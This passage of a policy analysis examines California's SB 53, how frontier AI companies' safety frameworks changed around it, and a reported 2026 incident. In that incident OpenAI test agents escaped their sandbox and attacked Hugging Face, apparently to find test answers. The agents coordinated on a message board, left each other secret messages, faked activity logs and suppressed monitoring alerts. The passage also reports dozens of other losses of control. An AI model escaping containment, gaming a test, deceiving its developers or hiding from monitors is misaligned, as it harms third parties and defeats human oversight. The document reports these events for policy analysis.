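The audit duty in Illinois is the largest difference. It helps satisfy the first condition for floor-targeting, that outsiders can see whether a firm meets the minimum. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company ran a promised test on time, which the public usually can't.

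Vague promises are hard to audit, however. If a framework commits a company to seek outside advice "as appropriate", an auditor can confirm little more than that somebody considered whether advice was appropriate. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against the document it wrote for SB 53, because she thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. Audits could also encourage vagueness, because a company that expects an auditor to catch every missed deadline has more reason to leave deadlines out.

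Michigan legislators have proposed a similar duty, but CSIS reports that their bill is not close to final approval. So far, nearly all the evidence about how companies respond to these laws comes from California.

### What companies had promised before the law

California's legislators knew they were writing existing practice into law. They state in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, although not every company reported enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

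Those policies varied a good deal in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored zero on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored better than statements about what the company "may" do. The table gives six companies' overall scores and their scores in two of the four areas.

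| Company | Overall | Safeguards and monitoring | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 54% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore have promised much more by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. For example, only Anthropic clearly documented having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve policies did not mention internal audit.

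These scores don't cluster, but we can't tell from them how far each company was above the legal minimum, because the criteria are much more demanding than SB 53. A policy full of discretionary wording would score badly but could still be legal. The scores also measure only what companies promised. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its policy committed it to sharing its evaluation results.

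Some companies had begun to weaken their policies before SB 53 took effect. In February 2025, xAI's draft policy committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, the policy said only that xAI "may" do such things. Google DeepMind's policy had named three internal councils that oversaw it, but the next version referred to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company gave a clear justification. To an observer who compared only the policies from early 2025 with those from late 2026, these changes would look like a response to the law.

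### Anthropic's two documents

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (19 December 2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, in a new document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023 and revised several times since, would remain voluntary. Anthropic said the RSP would reflect what it believed best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

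There is a reasonable case for keeping the two documents separate. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by number of casualties or amount of damage, whereas Anthropic's policy covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company wants to keep the policy focused on its main priorities instead of expanding it to cover every legal duty. A single document would also make lawyers more cautious about every experimental idea in it.

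Gallagher sees the arrangement as a way of avoiding obligations. She calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the RSP and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Stelling and colleagues also judged the RSP more comprehensive, and chose to score it for that reason. But the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which is still a category in the RSP after Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

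### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI says it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements". In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law.

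| | Both documents cover | The statutory framework also covers | The voluntary policy also contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, and sabotage by AI | Cyberattacks, and radiological and nuclear weapons | Regular reports on overall risk, public safety goals, and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a role for the Safety Advisory Group | Manipulation of people, and duties specific to the EU | Its own definitions of severe risk, which do not depend on legal compute thresholds, and a power for the board to reverse decisions |

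OpenAI's statutory framework matches the law closely. In it, OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once every 12 months and to publish material changes, with the reasons for them, within 30 days. SB 53 sets the same time limits for both. The framework's definition of severe harm includes the law's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

Almost any compliance document would match the legal deadlines, so this match is weak evidence that OpenAI aims for the legal minimum. A comparison with Anthropic's voluntary policy is more informative. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a revised policy on or before the date it takes effect. Publishing changes in advance is evidently feasible, but OpenAI chose the later legal deadline for its statutory framework.

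The two companies also give different people control over their documents. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its statutory framework and decides which are needed, although safety staff may propose changes and two boards review the important ones. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP propose changes to that policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that helps oversee the company. A legal department's job includes limiting the company's liability, so we expect it to prefer promises the company is unlikely to break.

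OpenAI's statutory framework contains some firm commitments. If the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It says it "may" seek advice from outside experts and will apply "appropriate" safeguards. An outsider would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken either promise.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

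Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft had all published safety policies before SB 53 took effect. (Microsoft's and OpenAI's documents are both called the Frontier Governance Framework but are unrelated.) It is less clear whether any of the four has since separated its legal duties from its voluntary promises, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

A dispute over Google shows how much SB 53 leaves to the company even when only one document is involved. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its policy, Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

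Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean the public had used it for seven days without a published evaluation. The inference is plausible, but Google's statement contradicts it.

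SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each company must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. Google could therefore affect when it had to report by how it wrote its definition.

xAI had set a definite limit in its August 2025 policy. It would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model for writing software. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. This looks like aiming for a threshold, though one score so close to the line could easily be chance. In any case xAI had written the threshold itself, and the coding model shows that it was willing to release a model above it.

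The evidence on Meta and Microsoft is thinner. Of the twelve policies, Meta's was the strongest at describing how a model might cause a catastrophe, and Microsoft's on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues recorded no revisions by either company during their study, so there is no evidence that they were weakening their policies ahead of the law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its statutory framework almost five months after SB 53 took effect, so it must have relied on something else until then, very probably the Preparedness Framework. In February, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, treated that policy as legally binding. OpenAI defended itself by arguing about what the policy meant, but if the policy had no legal force, it would have been much simpler to say so.

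The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for a model with this rating, to guard against misalignment such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

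OpenAI replied that it read the policy as requiring the safeguards only if a model with a High cybersecurity rating also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in the company's tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's system card.

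Several outside experts rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI safety, also found the wording clear. Their agreement is some evidence against the reading, but all three were critics of OpenAI's conduct in this case, and no court has ruled on the question.

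Even if OpenAI read its policy correctly, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admits it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI also seems to have treated cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It gave the model the higher cybersecurity rating because it couldn't rule out the danger. If it had applied the same rule to autonomy, it might well have had to add the safeguards. OpenAI could answer that its evidence against autonomy was stronger, but outsiders can't compare the two judgements.

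SB 53 may not fully protect a company that misreads its own framework in good faith. The law's good-faith exception covers a company's statements about risk or compliance, but the clause that penalises a company for failing to follow its framework has no such exception. A court could therefore believe that OpenAI was sincere and still find a violation.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or ruling has since become public. We can infer little from this about whether OpenAI complied, because an investigation may still be under way or the office may have decided that the case was too unclear to be worth bringing.

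The case does show SB 53 working in one respect. A small watchdog group could compare OpenAI's published policy with its published system card and find an apparent breach within days. Before 2026, the same comparison would have led only to bad press.

### Does punishing broken promises make promises vaguer?

A company that writes its own safety framework can reduce its risk of a breach by promising less, which a paper mill cannot do. SB 53 gives companies a reason to do this, because it penalises them for breaking their frameworks but not for writing vague ones.

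Suppose a company releases three models a year and promises 20 specific safety steps for each. If each step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one breach during the year is

1 − 0.98^60 = 70 percent

If the company makes only five of the steps specific and describes the others as things it "may" do, the chance falls to

1 − 0.98^15 = 26 percent

The company's staff could carry out the same 20 steps with the same care in both cases, but the public would have fewer promises to check.

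Fines alone probably wouldn't produce this response. At the maximum of $1 million each, the expected fines in the example would be $1.2 million a year with 20 specific steps and $300,000 with five. The difference is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The argument depends mainly on lawyers' caution and on the publicity that would follow an official finding of a breach.

The OpenAI case fits the argument well. In February critics accused the company of breaking a specific clause about safeguards. In May it published a new statutory framework without an equivalent clause. A critic making the same allegation under SB 53 would now have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate". OpenAI can still hold itself to the old clause through the Preparedness Framework, but SB 53 no longer clearly requires it to.

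The order of events doesn't prove that the dispute was the cause. OpenAI also needed a document for the EU's Code of Practice and may have been drafting one for months. Anthropic separated its two documents before SB 53 took effect, when nobody could yet have accused it of a breach. Vague promises were also already common before the law. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in August 2025, a month before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may also write flexible policies because they don't yet know which safeguards will work.

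Anthropic argues the opposite, that SB 53 ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments when models become more capable or competition intensifies. This is persuasive for promises in a statutory framework. If xAI or Google DeepMind made last year's changes to such a framework today, and the changes were material, the company would have to publish a justification within 30 days. The justification might be poor, but journalists and legislators would at least know that something had changed.

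Anthropic's argument is much weaker for promises outside the compliance framework that SB 53 requires. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the best-known commitment in its RSP. It explained the decision at length, but it did so by choice, and its own policy already required it to publish a record of changes. SB 53 would have required a justification only if Anthropic had put the same commitment in its compliance framework.

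SB 53 has some effect on voluntary policies because it bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that told the public it was following its voluntary policy while ignoring it could be breaking the law. But it can reduce this legal risk by describing its plans as aims. For example, Anthropic's policy now includes a public list of safety goals that the company says "are not hard commitments".

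The law therefore makes it harder to weaken a promise in a statutory framework, but also gives companies a reason to keep promises out of the framework. Regulators could reduce that incentive by setting minimum contents, such as a named test and a deadline for each danger. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, an unclear clause would become a legal risk for the company.

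### Did Anthropic fall back towards the legal minimum?

Anthropic described its earlier policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. It also dropped its unilateral promise to protect future models against theft by the most capable states, and now recommends such security for the whole industry.

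Several facts suggest that this isn't a case of a company falling back after a law set a lower minimum, although the dates alone would make it look like a clear one.

Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher reports another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy. Karnofsky said the old policy had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think the company had given in to this pressure. The German banks' experience shows why he was right to worry about it, since their estimates of risk fell once those estimates set their capital requirements.

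The policy also still goes well beyond what SB 53 requires. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It added reports every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost was comparable. A company simply cutting back to the legal minimum would have had no reason to add these commitments.

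Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change but later came to see it more positively. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and since 2024 the old policy had included a broad exception for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz was much more critical, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because it only has to make a safety argument that it finds convincing itself.

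Mowshowitz is right that the new policy constrains Anthropic less when it matters most, which is when safety conflicts with a release. The public can learn from an extra report that a risk is too high, but the report doesn't stop the company from accepting that risk. Anthropic did retreat, though its policy still goes well beyond the legal minimum.

It also continued an earlier trend. In 2025, when no American law bound frontier developers, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its first promises. The company's record of changes shows that in March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current one.

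Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its policy since February. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. Neither change brought the policy noticeably closer to what SB 53 requires.

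The company has also acted more cautiously than its written promises required. In November it delayed a major training run by at least six weeks, though it had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge because it depends on what the Preparedness Framework originally meant. In February, OpenAI "clarified" that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. This narrowed a safety promise if the critics read the framework correctly, but left the promise unchanged if OpenAI did. OpenAI has said it will continue to use and develop the policy.

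There is therefore good evidence that at least one leading company weakened a voluntary commitment after SB 53 took effect, but little evidence that the law caused the change. The law may have made it easier, because Anthropic had already met its legal duty with a separate document and could rewrite its voluntary policy without checking whether the new version still complied.

### Dangers that the law does not list

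Companies could also respond to SB 53 by focusing on the dangers it lists and neglecting others. The law covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. It doesn't cover manipulation of public opinion, or harm that builds up through many small incidents.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that listing a danger in a law may not achieve much. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law includes manipulation, which the EU's rules cover but California's do not. However, OpenAI has no risk tiers for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That judgement may be scientifically right, but it also means OpenAI could meet the requirement to address manipulation with a few paragraphs and no new test.

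Nothing in Anthropic's documents suggests that it has narrowed its attention to what California's law lists. Its voluntary policy has a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research, which SB 53 does not mention by name, and the company has revised that threshold twice since February. But revising a definition takes much less effort than testing models against it, so this is only weak evidence about how the company's researchers spend their time.

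System cards would be a better test, because an observer could compare how many evaluations each company publishes for dangers California lists and for dangers it doesn't, such as manipulation. The comparison would be most convincing for dangers that companies had already tested for in 2025, when SB 53 could not yet have influenced which dangers they tested for.

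## The OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, which fell below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. California officials later said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion to them. The case therefore gives unusually direct evidence of how a frontier developer handles a serious failure that it has no legal duty to report.

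OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other notes, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

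Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the breach with its tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. An event counts as a critical safety incident if it fits any of four descriptions, according to the text in AGORA.

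| SB 53's description | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and this "results in death or bodily injury" | No known injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm far below the law's figures |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no known injury |
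| A model deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The incident came closer to meeting the second description than it appears to in the table. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both as conduct that can pose a catastrophic risk. But the harm was far below the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

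The fourth description is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through it phrase by phrase soon after the attack. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. (KQED's statement that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of test therefore seems too broad.) The last phrase, on increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases that risk a little, and this attack injured nobody and did limited damage, far short of mass harm.

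The evidence of deception has since become stronger. METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack now depends mostly on whether the attack demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that it did, since hundreds of agents coordinated a real attack and OpenAI didn't notice.

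State officials read the law more narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR's findings came out, but the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to report an incident only if the model was deceptive and the risk had increased, even though officials often need the information in a report to judge whether either was the case.

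The intrusion would also have fallen below the reporting threshold in New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena found that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California's SB 53 does.

Even a reportable incident might not have become public. A report to California needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Cal OES treats these summaries as confidential too, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page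 where companies submit them. OpenAI therefore told the public more in its July announcement than SB 53 would have required even if the intrusion had met the threshold.

### What OpenAI did that SB 53 did not require

OpenAI also published a longer report on 26 August, in which it acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. The company gave access to METR and Redwood Research, a research group that studies how to control AI systems. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

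Some of these steps were expensive, and SB 53's reporting rule required none of them. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

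Anthropic also described cases in which its models had gone beyond their instructions, and Meta said on 6 August that one of its models had reached the internet by itself and hacked another company, according to an Associated Press story on SHOOTonline. SB 53's reporting rule didn't cover these events either. KQED had pointed out in July that the silence of companies such as Google DeepMind and xAI did not show that they had nothing to disclose.

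On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and that could expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger security rules throughout a model's development. This was a change of position for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until he had signed it.

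The request is weaker evidence than the pause in training, because a company gives up little by asking for a law. California's legislative session was in its final days, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendments failed. The wording would also cover an attack on another company, like the incident that was already publicly known, but not one in which agents took over OpenAI's own systems. The stronger internal security that OpenAI separately requested would help prevent such an attack, but wouldn't necessarily reveal one that had happened.

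### More than 80 losses of control

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains the strongest evidence that OpenAI disclosed less than its public statements suggest. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Bonta says the known attacks reached databases of widely used code, a foreign government's health records and critical systems inside OpenAI.

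If the figures are right, OpenAI kept more than 50 losses of control from the public, possibly without breaking SB 53's reporting rule. But it also disclosed 27 that the state's reading of the rule probably didn't require it to report, and a company aiming strictly for the legal minimum would have disclosed none of them. Which incidents OpenAI left out matters more than what share it disclosed. It may have published the important cases and left out brief, harmless ones, or it may have published the cases that suited it and left out attacks as serious as the one on Hugging Face. Nobody can judge this without a list of the incidents, and Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the full set.

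He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A subpoena is a legal demand, so if this response violated it, OpenAI did less than the legal minimum.

The outside investigation had limits too. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in Mission Local, thought the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

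OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. The comparison with other labs has some force, because a company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and the count of 80 could partly reflect a better search. But a better search doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from an investigator.

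### Why did OpenAI admit that its agents were responsible?

A company that is deciding whether to disclose a failure has to consider whether someone else will reveal it. Suppose disclosure costs the company D in lost trust and legal trouble, exposure by somebody else costs a larger amount E, and the chance of exposure is p. Disclosure pays when

p × E > D

If exposure harms the company three times as much as disclosure, the company should disclose whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. For the Hugging Face intrusion, that chance was probably close to 1, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and had records of the attack. For a loss of control that never leaves the company's own network, the chance may be close to zero.

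| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | A different unreleased OpenAI model had left its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| By 29 July | A 23-page account of the attack, with seven further bullet points from OpenAI | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
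| 26 August | A fuller report on the attack | OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |

The record fits this explanation fairly well. OpenAI's disclosures on 20 and 21 July both concerned events that had left traces outside the company. The German case may be an exception, because there was a victim and OpenAI still hadn't disclosed it, though the company may not have known by then that its agents were involved. Anthropic provides a clearer counterexample. When a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, the model went further than the researcher asked, and Anthropic disclosed this even though outsiders would have had little chance of discovering it.

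Hugging Face's discovery of the intrusion explains why OpenAI admitted responsibility, but not why it then published more and paused some training. Pressure on its reputation was probably part of the reason. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and other AI executives were also demanding details. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its records, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Neighbours influenced the paper mills under much the same conditions: somebody had detected the harm, people had organised around it, and officials with power were listening. None of these conditions is met when only OpenAI knows about an incident.

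Some observers thought OpenAI welcomed the attention. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The company could imply that its unreleased models were extraordinarily good at hacking and take credit for holding them back. This may have influenced the announcement's tone, but it is a poor explanation for why OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, because the disclosure helped bring on a state investigation and a lawsuit that seeks OpenAI's profits from the conduct.

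Competitive advantage explains the request for a stronger law better than it explains the disclosure. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new monitoring duties could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to afford the staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025 while arguing for fewer state rules. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so extending the law only for those developers would mostly affect OpenAI's large rivals. OpenAI was already paying for better monitoring and would gain if those rivals had to pay too. Kimura thought the rules might be useful as well as convenient for OpenAI.

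### Why California sued under older laws

The caption of Bonta's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53, although it is the state's main law on this kind of company.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. If OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion to the state, it didn't violate the law by not reporting it. The law also doesn't set standards for how secure a sandbox must be or how closely a developer must watch its agents. Bonta's main complaint is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it should have known was flawed, and SB 53 doesn't directly forbid that.

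The older laws are much broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so Bonta can argue both that the testing was unfair to the public and that OpenAI's assurances about it were misleading. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, and Bonta argues that unsafe testing is one because it endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer. Under these laws, a court could also order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, as Bonta wants, whereas SB 53 mainly offers fines.

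SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies the Preparedness Framework, which calls for continuous monitoring, as one of those policies.

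That allegation matters because, by the time of the attack, the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's voluntary policy and no longer its statutory framework. SB 53 largely doesn't cover promises in a voluntary policy, but the Unfair Competition Law can. If Bonta wins on this point, a company will gain less than it hoped from putting its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy rather than its statutory framework. It could respond by honoring those promises, or by making fewer promises in either document.

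The penalties depend on how a court counts violations. Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted each of a million misled users as a separate violation, the total would be $5 billion. OpenAI can't know in advance which figure would be closer to the actual penalty.

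### What general liability adds to a legal minimum

A statute like SB 53 sets fixed requirements, and the state can't punish a company under it for conduct those requirements allow. Under general liability law, a company that meets every reporting duty can still lose a lawsuit if a court finds its conduct unfair or dangerous. Unlike the statute, liability therefore gives the company a reason to keep reducing the risk of an accident after it has met the fixed requirements.

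Suppose a developer can meet its statutory duties by spending $10 million a year on containing its test models. More spending reduces the chance of a serious escape. Such an escape leads to $300 million in legal costs only if the authorities learn enough to sue. The table shows the developer's containment spending plus its expected legal costs.

| Spending on containment | Chance of an escape in a year | Total cost if every escape leads to liability | Total cost if one escape in four does |
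|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | $70 million | $25 million |
| $20 million | 10% | $50 million | $27.5 million |
| $30 million | 5% | $45 million | $33.8 million |
| $40 million | 2.5% | $47.5 million | $41.9 million |

If every escape leads to liability, the developer does best by spending $30 million, three times what the statute requires, but if only one in four does, it does best by spending the legal minimum. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to exceed the minimum only if outsiders find out about accidents, and SB 53 mostly leaves it to the company, a journalist or the victim to reveal them.

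Liability also makes disclosure riskier. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October statement that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that OpenAI would have been safer saying less. Arnold and Llerena similarly write that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A broader reporting duty would reduce this disadvantage, since every developer would have to report the same kinds of event. The state could also protect candid companies by keeping routine reports confidential or publishing them only in combined form.

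Liability could have less effect if judges came to treat compliance with SB 53 as proof of reasonable care, much as they accepted employers' complaint procedures as evidence of fair treatment. A developer would then gain little from the extra $20 million of containment in the example. Bonta's case is an early test of whether judges will do this, because OpenAI can point out that state officials said it had no duty to report.

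### Newsom's order and the unchanged definition

In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). CalMatters described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

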